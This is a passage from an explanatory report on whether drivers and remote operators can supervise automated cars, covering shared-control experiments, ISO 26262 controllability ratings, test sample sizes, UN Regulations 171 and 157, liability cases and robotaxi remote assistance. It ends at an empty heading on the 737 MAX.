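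A supervisor might benefit from feeling the command without sharing control. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) asked 10 people to identify which of three moving targets a hidden operator was following with a cursor. The operator's joystick set the cursor's speed, so the joystick moved before the cursor's position had noticeably changed. Participants were correct 88.3% of the time when they could feel the joystick's movements, 84.7% when they could see them, and 86.6% when they had only the cursor. Only the difference between feeling and seeing was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that feeling the command is better than not having it.

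*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* provides the strongest comparison for silent failures in steering. George, Suryana and colleagues tested 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. Each driver completed four automated runs with haptic shared control and four with traded control. In every automated run, the automation silently failed to account for a motorcycle and steered towards it.

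With haptic shared control, drivers reacted much sooner, by 1.33 standard deviations, but their smallest time to collision increased by only 0.35 standard deviations. Their strongest steering input also took less force. There was no clear difference in how smoothly the car moved or how much the driver and the automation worked against each other.

The large difference in reaction time may partly reflect how George and colleagues measured reactions. They counted a reaction as beginning when the driver's force opposed the automation's in shared control, but when the driver gained authority over the steering in traded control. Time to collision does not depend on these definitions, so it is better evidence that shared control helped.

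George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method and do not expect them to apply generally. The participants were mostly students and academics. They faced no real danger and could not change the car's speed. Both forms of control were simple; traded control, for example, had no take-over warning. The experiment was too short to show how people adapt over days. Because the automation always failed while the human could do better, the results provide little evidence about cases in which the driver is wrong and the automation is right.

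Two other experiments suggest that haptic control can help drivers when time is short and when they are controlling speed. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) reports that when drivers in a study by Mulder and Abbink had 1.4 s before contact, they hit obstacles in 15.2% of cases with haptic shared control and 21.2% with manual control. In *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022), 24 drivers followed other cars round a simulated ring road at up to about 20 km/h. In one condition, the automation operated the pedals. In another, drivers pressed the accelerator themselves while the automation made it stiffer or softer to suggest a speed. After eight minutes, the automation stopped tracking the car ahead without alerting the driver.

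Five of the 24 drivers had a collision when using full pedal automation, and none did with the haptic pedal. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), but drivers clearly kept a larger gap with the haptic pedal. The fault was also milder with the haptic pedal, because it only made the pedal easier to press, while full automation pressed the accelerator itself. The milder fault is an advantage of the design, but it means the result does not show how much more alert the drivers were.

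Haptic control takes away much of the relief that automation offers, since the driver has to keep steering or pressing a pedal. It also performs less well than full automation. Full pedal automation cleared the simulated traffic jam in every run, while the jam persisted in two of 24 runs with the haptic pedal and nine of 24 with manual driving. The strength of the force is also hard to choose. Drivers may not notice a weak force, but some of George and colleagues' drivers complained that a strong one pushed them in a direction they did not want to go.

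### Interventions that are easy to reverse

Drivers may hesitate to intervene if it means switching off the whole system. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) proposes that people should be able to change what an automated system does quickly, temporarily and reversibly, while it remains ready to resume. He gives the example of lorry drivers who switch off an emergency braking assistant because it brakes when cars join the motorway close in front of them. Some then forget to switch it back on. A button could instead suspend the assistant for a set time, after which it would resume and notify the driver.

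Herrmann's six levels of intervention require increasing amounts of planning. For a system that acts continuously, such as a self-parking car, they are:

1. Pause the system, for example until a group of children has passed.
2. Take over detailed control for a while.
3. Temporarily change the data, a threshold or a rule that the system uses, for example to make the car turn earlier so that it stays off the soil around a tree.
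4. Make such a change as an experiment, to see what happens.
5. Change what the system will do during some future period.
6. Influence one or more processes while taking account of side effects on others.

When only a few seconds remain, a driver can pause or take over but has no time to change a rule. The higher levels are useful earlier, when a person can prevent a fault they expect.

Easier interventions can lower the miss rate because people can act on weaker suspicions. Intervening is worthwhile when the probability of a fault multiplied by the harm it would prevent exceeds the harm it would cause. If a fault would do 1,000 times as much harm as a brief pause, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above one in 1,000. If the only option is a complete shutdown that does as much harm as 20 pauses, intervening is worthwhile only when the chance is above one in 50, and by then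 there may be too little time left.

If the system resumes control automatically after an intervention, the person may think they still have control. Herrmann therefore requires the system to show clearly when an intervention begins and ends. In George and colleagues' version of traded control, the automation began to regain authority about a second after the driver stopped applying force, and some drivers found the changes abrupt.

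Herrmann also wants the system to record interventions. If drivers suspend the braking assistant at every motorway entrance, the manufacturer should change the assistant rather than expect them to keep correcting it. Such records could reveal flaws that otherwise stay hidden when test drivers intervene as a precaution. Herrmann derived his levels from theory and did not test them, and he knows of no complete interface that offers them all.

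### Meaningful human control

A driver who can correct a car may still lack meaningful control over it. George and colleagues explain that meaningful human control has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant people, such as a driver's wish to stay behind a cyclist or lawmakers' reasons for a speed limit. The tracing condition requires that responsibility for that behaviour be traceable to at least one person.

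Tracking human reasons differs from supervisability. A car that never stops at red lights does not track its driver's reasons, since the driver wants to stop, but it is easy to supervise. A car that stops at all but one of a million red lights tracks human reasons very well, but its driver will probably miss the single failure. Tracing is more closely related to supervisability. If a manufacturer names the driver as responsible for faults that nobody could correct in time, the driver is blamed for harm they could not prevent.

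George and colleagues asked drivers after each run whether they felt in control and responsible, and whether the car seemed to understand them. Drivers rated the car's understanding lower when they had to work against its steering more. The automation followed a fixed path and had no understanding of them, so the ratings reflected how well that path happened to match their intentions.

Drivers who reacted later also tended to report feeling more in control, perhaps because a late reaction requires a larger and more noticeable correction. Drivers felt responsible with both kinds of steering, presumably in part because the experimenters had told them to intervene. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on drivers' reports of feeling in control or responsible to show that they can supervise its car.

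### Stopping without the driver

When a fault leaves too little time for anyone to respond, a manufacturer can design the car to handle the fault itself. This usually requires redundancy, such as a second sensor, computer or brake circuit that takes over when the first fails and brings the car to a safe stop. Redundancy lowers the rate of faults that reach the driver, and an automatic stop also helps when the driver does not respond. Koopman wants cars to respond to an inattentive driver by warning them, driving more cautiously and, if the driver still does not respond, stopping somewhere safe for the situation.

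The backup has to keep steering and watching for traffic until the car stops, which takes 17 s and 278 m when braking gently from 120 km/h at 2 m/s². Stopping in a motorway lane can be deadly. Both of the fatal Ford crashes in early 2024 involved stationary cars. To stop more safely, the car may have to reach the hard shoulder, which takes more sensing and steering.

A safe stop also needs a trigger. A broken sensor may be easy to detect, but a camera that misses a lorry may appear to work normally. The car can detect such a fault only if data from another source conflicts with the camera's. Suppose the main system alone would cause a crash once every 10,000 miles. If a backup catches 99% of these faults, the car would crash once every million miles. But if glare blinds both systems in one fault out of 10, and the backup catches 99% of the rest, the car would crash about once every 92,000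 miles.

### Whether to skip supervised automation

Banks and colleagues argue that people should either drive or have no part in driving, which implies that manufacturers should not sell supervised automation. On this view, the measures above only make an unsuitable job somewhat easier, and a manufacturer should wait to sell automation until its car can stop safely without help.

Koopman is less absolute. He thinks supervised automation can be safe if the car is designed around human limits, manages the driver's attention and prevents use outside its design domain. Gold and colleagues argue that no automated system will ever be completely reliable, so the driver remains an important fallback.

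Manufacturers have a reason not to wait, because a supervisor who catches 99 faults in 100 prevents as many crashes as making the automation 100 times as reliable. But the supervisor must still catch 99 in 100 after months of uneventful driving, and the experiments in which attentive drivers failed to act give good reason to doubt that this would happen.

Skipping supervised automation would not end human supervision, because companies would still test driverless cars with someone at the wheel. Koopman notes that such a test car is difficult in practice to tell from a Level 2 car. The supervisors would at least be trained employees, whom a company can select, monitor and relieve after a short shift.

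The case for skipping supervision is strongest for cars that handle nearly every situation on a trip, because their drivers get the least practice at catching faults. It is weaker for features that keep the driver steering or that reach their limits on every trip. If a manufacturer cannot show that drivers catch its car's faults, it could still use the same software as a backup, with the person driving and the car intervening only when the driver makes a mistake.

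## How supervisability is tested and what the rules require

To show that drivers catch its car's faults, a manufacturer needs a definition of success and a test strict enough to expose failure. The car industry has had a definition since 2011, when ISO 26262 was first published. The standard covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles and includes a rating of how well drivers can cope with them.

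### Controllability classes

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause, such as the steering pulling to one side on a motorway, and rate each event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4, the class for situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability has four classes:

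| Class | Meaning | Drivers who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult or impossible to control | Fewer than 90% |

The ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how much safety work the manufacturer must do. The levels range from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent, as Mohan (2018) explains in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*. When all three ratings are at least 1, the standard's table is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

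A steering fault that could kill people in everyday driving is rated S3 and E4. If engineers also rate it C3, the steering has to meet ASIL D. A C2 rating lowers the requirement to ASIL C, and a C1 rating lowers it to ASIL B, which prescribes fewer methods of design, testing and review. The standard's target for random hardware failures is also looser at ASIL B, at fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, compared with fewer than one in 100 million at ASIL D.

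This is reasonable if the rating is right. Suppose half of all drivers would miss a C3 fault and 1% would miss a C1 fault. At the target failure rates, the ASIL D design would then produce an uncorrected fault every 200 million hours and the ASIL B design one every billion hours. But on Volvo's test track, 28% of drivers hit the obstacle. If the same share missed a fault rated C1, the rating would be too favourable, and the ASIL B design would produce an uncorrected fault every 36 million hours, more than five times as often as the ASIL D design.

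Engineers following the standard assume a driver who is fit to drive, trained and careful. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues note that the controllability classes are based on an attentive driver. This is reasonable for ordinary steering or brakes, since people who drive by hand have to pay attention. With Level 2 automation, the same fault could belong in C1 during an owner's first week and in C3 a year later, but engineers rate it once, before the car goes on sale.

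ISO 26262 also leaves out many of the faults that matter most for supervision. A camera that works as designed but cannot recognise a lorry lying on its side has not malfunctioned. A separate standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers such limits.

Shinde and colleagues propose to extend controllability to cars without a driver. They would assess "transferability" instead of the driver's reaction, meaning the car's ability to hand over to its own backup and reach a safe state in time. Their classes run from T0, for a seamless and fully redundant transition, to T3, for a car with no achievable fallback. They would also assess how well pedestrians and other road users can anticipate what the car will do.

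Their proposal sets stricter requirements for evidence than the existing classes do. A manufacturer would have to state the type of fault, the driving conditions and the number of tests, and base the class on the lower end of the confidence interval instead of the average. It would also have to compare the designed fallback with the achievable one, since the hard shoulder a car is designed to pull onto may be blocked. The proposal covers Levels 4 and 5, so it does not solve the problem of inattentive Level 2 drivers. But engineers could make Level 2 tests similarly rigorous by stating how long drivers had used the system and how many faults they had seen by the time of the test.

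### The fault-tolerant time interval

Some faults become dangerous before any driver could react, so the car itself has to limit them. ISO 26262 defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time between a fault occurring and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. A safety mechanism, such as a second processor that checks the commands to the steering motor, has to detect the fault and react within that interval, which is distinct from the time available to the driver.

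The violent swerve from the lane-drift example shows how the two are connected. At a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the car covered the 0.9 m to the lane line in 0.77 s, and only 5% of drivers acted in time. Suppose a safety mechanism cuts off the faulty steering after τ seconds, and the car then keeps drifting at the sideways speed it has reached. It gets to the line after:

t = τ/2 + 0.3/τ

Under the same illustrative response times, a cut-off after 0.2 s leaves the driver 1.6 s, and 56% of drivers act in time. A cut-off after 0.1 s leaves 3.05 s, and 96% act in time. The mechanism has to react within 0.12 s to give 90% of drivers enough time, which is the boundary of C2, and within 0.08 s to give 99% enough time, which is the boundary of C1.

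A difference of a few hundredths of a second in the electronics can thus determine whether the fault is supervisable. But a second processor can only detect that the motor is turning further than the software commanded. Like a cap on steering, this check does not help when the software plans the wrong path, unless the second processor has its own information about the road.

### How many drivers a test needs

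To justify a controllability class, a manufacturer can expose drivers to a fault on a test track or in a simulator and count how many cope. If the true success rate is p, the chance that all 20 drivers in a test succeed is p²⁰, which is about 5% for p = 0.86. A perfect result with 20 drivers therefore supports only a success rate of at least about 86% with 95% confidence.

The number of drivers needed to support a success rate p, if none of them fails, is:

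n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

Supporting 90% takes 29 drivers, and supporting 99% takes 299. If one driver fails, the numbers rise to 46 and 473.

A European code of practice for driver assistance systems, produced by the industry research project RESPONSE 3, accepts 20 successes out of 20 as evidence for C2. It states that this result proves a controllability of 85%, although C2 begins at 90%. A design that only 85% of drivers can control belongs in C3, but it would pass this test about 4% of the time. If a manufacturer tested ten such designs, the chance that at least one passed would be about one in three. Reviewers therefore need to see the failed tests too.

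The code of practice gives three ways to confirm that a system is controllable. The development team can recommend approval directly if the evidence is clear, a panel of experts can judge the system, or the manufacturer can test it with drivers. The code covers normal use, system limits and failures. Participants in driver tests should be "naive", meaning they know no more about the system than a future customer would. The test team decides beforehand what counts as a pass, so it cannot excuse a clumsy response afterwards.

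Naive participants are important because people who expect a fault respond sooner. Mole and colleagues cite an estimate that surprise adds about a second to the response time. If a fault leaves drivers 3 s to respond, 96% act in time under the illustrative distribution, and a group of 20 has a 43% chance of all doing so. If surprise delays each driver by a second, only 76% act in time, and the group's chance falls to about 0.5%. A test with forewarned participants could therefore approve a design that would almost certainly fail with surprised drivers.

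A fault can surprise each person only once or twice, so a manufacturer cannot replace 299 drivers with 20 who complete 15 runs each. Repeated runs by one person are also little evidence of how other people would do. If the fault comes after half an hour of uneventful driving, testing 299 drivers takes about 150 hours of driving. Testing drivers who have each used the system for a month requires 299 months of use in total, which would be very hard to get on a test track.

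Carmakers could collect far more data from cars already on the road. A large fleet may produce 299 faults in a day. But carmakers would need records that distinguish interventions that corrected a real fault from needless ones. The faults also endanger people who did not agree to take part in a test. A carmaker could use such records to check a controllability rating, but it would still need other evidence before the first car goes on sale.

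### The safety case for test drivers

Companies that test unfinished software on public roads face a similar problem. Under ISO 26262, as Mohan summarises it, a safety case has to argue that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence shows the system satisfies them. For a car supervised by a test driver, this includes evidence that the car's failures are compatible with human supervision, which is Koopman and Osyk's condition.

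The evidence for that condition gets harder to collect as the car improves. To support a claim that its drivers miss no more than one fault in 100, a company needs them to catch 299 faults in a row. With a fault every 13 miles, Templeton's figure for Uber, this takes about 3,900 miles. With a fault every 80,000 miles, his figure for Waymo, it takes about 24 million miles.

The company could instead stage faults, for example by making the car drift on a closed road without telling the driver when. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. Staged faults measure drivers' performance but also keep drivers expecting faults, so the company can't assume that the measured miss rate will last after the tests stop.

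A safety case for test drivers also has to cover the controls. If the driver presses the brake or an emergency button, the automation has to give up control every time, even when its main computer has crashed. Otherwise an alert driver with enough time could still fail to stop the car. After a software update, the company has to review the case, because the new version may fail less often but more suddenly.

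### UN Regulation 171

For cars on sale, the most detailed rules on supervision come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, notes in *UN working party cautious on driving features* (2025) that the EU, the UK and Japan apply UNECE standards, but the United States does not for assisted driving. Under the UNECE system, a manufacturer must get each type of car approved before selling it.

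UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. Its introduction acknowledges that drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less over time. The driver nevertheless remains responsible.

The regulation requires the system's actions to remain controllable, including those caused by failures, reaching a limit or switching off. Manufacturers must account for the driver's potential reaction time so that the driver can intervene safely at any moment. They may do this, for instance, by limiting the steering or monitoring the driver. The paragraph on controllability doesn't specify a reaction time or the share of drivers who must intervene successfully. The manufacturer explains its approach to the approval authority, which checks it through a document audit and tests on tracks and public roads.

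Some of the limits are loose. In normal lane-keeping, the sideways acceleration may reach 3 m/s² and may change at up to 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second. This matches the weakest cap in the earlier comparison of steering limits, under which fewer than one in five drivers would act in time. The regulation therefore has to rely on other safeguards against steering movements that are wrong but within the limits.

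The system has to monitor both the driver's hands and the driver's gaze. In the original version, a request to hold the wheel comes at the latest after 5 s with the hands off, or after 10 s if the system can confirm that the driver is watching the road. The latest permitted responses to a driver who looks away and does not look back are as follows:

| Time since the driver looked away | Response | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
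|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Request to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 s | Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 s | Instruction to take control immediately | 469 m |
| 18 s | The car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 650 m |

If the car starts this kind of stop more than once, the driver cannot switch the system on again until the next trip. These deadlines are much shorter than the warning stages in the 2020 Tesla, where the silent stage alone could last 15 s. But by the earlier formula, a driver who looks away 20% of the time, in glances of just under 5 s, never triggers the first request and still misses about 14% of faults that leave 3 s to respond.

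UNECE requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances but leaves the method to them. A look back at the road must last at least 0.2 s, and longer if the situation requires it. The San Antonio driver's last glance before the crash lasted 0.2 s. According to the introduction, current monitoring cannot directly detect a driver whose mind is not on driving.

### Hands-free driving and manoeuvres without approval

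The first version of Regulation 171 reserved space for hands-free driving and for manoeuvres that the system starts by itself. UNECE's *UN R171* (2024) proposed a first set of amendments to allow both. According to ETSC, the rules at first permitted these features only on motorways and required the driver to hold the wheel during lane changes that the system started.

A second set of amendments goes further. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a car may overtake without the driver's approval, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel on all other roads, including city streets. The driver must keep looking ahead. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the amendments were adopted, and DonanımHaber's *Tesla FSD için Avrupa'da kritik aşamaya geçiliyor*, a Turkish news report, gave January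 2027 as the expected start date.

Under the original regulation, the system must give at least 3 s notice before a manoeuvre it initiates, "where possible". The announced lane change in the earlier example had the same notice, but in a city the reason for a manoeuvre often appears less than 3 s before the car has to act.

UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before amending them again, and that Norway's representative raised a similar question. The chair of the task force replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The reply did not address their question. Regulators can have good reason to permit a new use, but they still need to know how well drivers supervised the previous one. Norway welcomed the stricter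 driver monitoring but warned that the new features might bring assistance too close to automated driving.

ETSC objects that a driver who looks at the road may not be mentally ready to intervene, and the Volvo experiments support this. Hands-free driving probably reduces protection most against sudden swerves, because holding the wheel is most likely to help then.

Before these amendments, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that RDW has since approved an update that warns drivers earlier and counts a lapse of attention during a manoeuvre as a full violation. Ten other countries have recognised the Dutch approval. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) reports that EU member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December.

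Outsiders cannot easily check whether drivers can supervise Tesla's driver assist. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that the Dutch approval file is sealed and that Tesla redacted its explanations of two fatal US crashes in which its cars had stopped in live traffic lanes. ETSC wants an EU agency to investigate such crashes, because Europe has no central authority like NHTSA to collect reports of them.

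### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. UNECE later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The driver must stay in the seat, belted and able to respond.

When the system reaches a limit, it issues a take-over request and normally keeps driving for at least 10 s to give the driver time to respond before it begins a safe stop. In a severe failure, it may begin the stop at once. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

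At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m in 10 s. If the driver doesn't respond and the car then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 163 m to stop. Few sensors could reliably recognise an obstacle from 524 m away, so the car can't give 10 s of warning for every hazard. It can do so for events it can predict, such as the end of a motorway marked on its map, but it has to handle the rest itself.

Some people may also take longer than 10 s to respond, as the slowest drivers did in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment without time pressure. Under Regulation 157, their car would then stop by itself. Under Regulation 171, the car also stops, but only if its monitor detects that the driver has disengaged. This does not protect a Level 2 driver who watches the road but fails to act.

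In June 2026, UNECE also recorded the adoption of a wider regulation for automated driving systems. The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that regulators should not transfer responsibility to the user while an automated system is driving, or underestimate the demands on people who have to supervise.

### The United States and China

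US manufacturers certify their own cars, and no federal standard prescribes a take-over time or a driver monitoring system for Level 2 systems. NHTSA usually acts after cars are sold, when it suspects a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

Two Tesla recalls show that a defect can lie either in how the automation behaves or in how the car supports its supervisor. In 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because Full Self-Driving could roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. An attentive driver could easily have braked, but the behaviour still counted as a defect. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over the controls that were supposed to keep drivers engaged with Autopilot.

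Driver misuse does not necessarily protect a manufacturer either. In a 1975 case about truck wheels that broke when owners overloaded them, a federal appeals court held that General Motors had to allow for misuse it could reasonably foresee. For the same reason, NHTSA is interested in what companies tell their customers. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would effectively allow drivers to text while using Full Self-Driving, and UA.News reports that NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain his statement.

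The American approach lets companies improve their systems quickly, and the regulator can learn from crashes that no approval test would have included. But by then, drivers have already failed to correct the faults. The European approach can stop an unsuitable design before sale, but only if the approval tests include surprised and experienced users. Neither approach requires a manufacturer to show what share of drivers can correct a given fault.

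China is developing a mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance", its term for Level 2. The industry ministry published a draft in September 2025 and planned to apply it to new models from 2027. The draft requires cars to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze. In April 2025, a few weeks after the fatal Xiaomi crash in Anhui, the ministry had told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems can do. China's representative told UNECE in January 2026 that the country was following Regulation 171 closely while it worked on its own standard.

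### Who answers when the driver had no realistic chance

Regulation 171 makes the driver responsible no matter how little time a fault leaves to respond, so the law can require more than a driver can do. Koopman describes a "Level 2 loophole" that lets a company put highly automated software on public roads and avoid the rules for automated vehicles, as long as it names a human as the driver. The company can then blame that person for not intervening when the software makes a mistake.

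Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed that courts treat the driving software as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human. If the software ran a red light, the manufacturer would be liable just as a negligent human driver would be. An injured pedestrian would not have to prove a flaw in the source code, which usually requires expensive experts.

Britain makes a similar distinction for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driver's seat of an authorised car is immune from prosecution for how the car drives while the automation is on, but must take over when asked to with adequate notice. Drivers using Level 2 systems do not have this immunity.

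Criminal blame has tended to fall on the person in the driver's seat. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the test operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In civil cases, courts can divide responsibility.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla on Autopilot had driven through a junction and struck a parked car and two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was looking for it with his foot on the accelerator. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to him and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

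Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, because he had taken his eyes off the road and overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, though Tesla could still appeal. Another jury could decide differently on similar facts, and the verdict did not establish how much time a Level 2 car must give its driver to react.

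Manufacturers have a serious case for holding drivers responsible. The driver chooses when to use the feature, can switch it off at any time and has agreed to supervise it. If manufacturers had to pay for every crash, some drivers might watch the road less, and companies might withdraw features that prevent more crashes than they cause. The driver in the Florida crash broke a rule that every motorist knows by searching the floor for a phone, and it is clear without a reaction test that someone doing that cannot supervise a car.

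The case for blaming the driver is much weaker when an attentive driver could not have corrected the fault, because blame cannot prevent the fault from happening again. Only the manufacturer can make the fault develop more slowly, add a warning or remove the fault. Only the manufacturer could have tested the fault on 299 unsuspecting drivers before the car went on sale. A court could reasonably ask for those results before accepting that the driver should have intervened.

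## Remote operators, pilots and users of software agents

A remote operator sees the road through cameras and a network, and the delay takes up some of the time available to correct a fault. In the lane-drift example with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², the car reached the line after 1.34 s, and about 39% of drivers acted in time. If the video and the operator's commands together take 0.3 s to travel, operators have 1.04 s to act, and only 18% do so in time. For the gentle drift, the same delay lowers the share only from 96% to 93%.

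Companies usually quote the delay in one direction, but a remote driver has to wait for the signal to travel both ways. Motional, which develops robotaxis, gave US Senate staff figures of 300 ms from the car to the operator and 80 ms back. With a total delay of 380 ms, only 13% of operators would correct the middle fault in time. Even this assumes the operator is already watching that car.

### When a car needs a remote operator

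One person could supervise many cars if each needed attention only occasionally. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, by researchers at MIT, works out how many operators a fleet would need for joining a motorway. In its model, an operator takes control only when a collision is physically possible. The model calculates the furthest each car could travel in the next t seconds from its speed v and its maximum acceleration a:

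d = vt + ½at²

If both the joining car and a car on the motorway could reach the merge point within a set time t, an operator takes over the joining car. The researchers set t at 5 to 8 s, based on how long people have needed to take control safely. A motorway car travelling at 30 m/s that can accelerate at 1 m/s² could cover 272 m in 8 s, so any such car within 272 m of the merge point would count. This rule is cautious, since many of these cars would never come close to a collision. But it depends on positions and speeds, so it alerts the operator even if the automation has planned a bad merge and failed to detect the error.

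Sometimes several cars need an operator at once. The model assumes that calls come at random and independently of one another. A car that finds every operator busy goes unsupervised, because a merge cannot wait. If A is the average number of operators that would be busy if there were always one free, and k is the actual number of operators, then:

share of calls unanswered = (Aᵏ/k!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᵏ/k!)

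Suppose 1,200 merges an hour each need an operator for 30 s, so that A is 10. Ten operators could handle evenly spaced calls, but random calls sometimes bunch together, so 21% of the cars would find nobody free. With 20 operators, the share falls to 0.19%, or about two cars an hour.

Hiring more operators doesn't reduce the rate at which they make mistakes. If they mishandle 1% of the merges they supervise, that adds 12 failures an hour, for a total of about 14. Doubling the number of operators to 40 would still leave 12 failures an hour, while halving the number of calls would leave about six, even with the original 20 operators. The MIT model counts only unanswered calls, so it understates this benefit of reducing the need for supervision.

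Cars on the motorway can prevent calls by reporting where they are about to be, so the model no longer has to include every position they could reach. They can also slow down to open a gap, which holds back the human drivers behind them. In one of the paper's examples, the estimated chance that a given human-driven car would trigger a call fell by about 44% with five cooperative cars and by about 68% with 15.

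### Remote advice

Most robotaxi companies avoid remote driving. Their cars send a person a request for advice, for instance about an unusual road closure, and the automation decides whether and how to follow it. A slow answer mostly just causes a delay, if the car is safe while it waits. According to Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), Aurora, which operates driverless lorries, requires a lorry to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway.

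Waiting for a person's answer can cause harm. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, but Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the requests piled up and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

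The assumption that cars request help independently of one another failed during the power cut. Suppose 70 operators each take 30 s to answer a request. If 3,000 cars each make one request an hour at random times, only 25 operators are busy on average, and a car almost never has to wait. But if 1,000 cars request help at the same moment, the last one waits about seven minutes. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking one another. An operator might therefore have to free one car before another could follow any advice.

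Remote advice also helps only with problems that the car detects. Waymo's agents do not watch cars for faults, so when a car misses one, only a passenger or someone on the street can intervene. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after the company's cars entered construction zones. If a car does not detect that it is entering a construction zone, nothing prompts it to request help.

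A separate onboard monitor could report some faults that would otherwise go unannounced. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe one that checks whether a zone around the vehicle is free of obstacles and can pass control to a remote operator. They tested it in a laboratory and on a test field, using parcel delivery as the example. An operator could also take partial control, for instance by slowing the vehicle as it passes a broken-down car, and then return full control to the automation. German law already requires driverless vehicles to have a technical supervisor who can stop them or authorise particular manoeuvres.

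### What robotaxi companies disclosed

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. All seven refused to say how often they intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 ms to at least 300 ms, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 ms. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The report cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, but according to the report, nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice.

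Waymo replied that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. The median one-way delay was 150 ms for the American centres and 250 ms for those abroad. Waymo said that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the agent's time to review the situation, and that the car resolves most requests by itself before the answer arrives.

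This is hard to reconcile with an often-quoted figure for how often Waymo's cars ask for help. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) cites a rate of 0.3 requests per thousand miles in 2023. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo now reports, that rate would produce about seven requests an hour worldwide, leaving 70 agents with almost nothing to do. Either the rate has risen or, more likely, the figure leaves out many kinds of request.

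Tesla is an exception to the rule against remote driving. As a last resort, its operators may take direct control once the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 m during a 0.3 s delay, compared with 9.4 m at 70 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but said it had used the tool only in training.

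All the companies said that their cars would reject dangerous advice. But according to Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The car had asked for help and received an answer, so the incident can't be explained by a fault that the car failed to report or a request that went unanswered.

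### The 737 MAX

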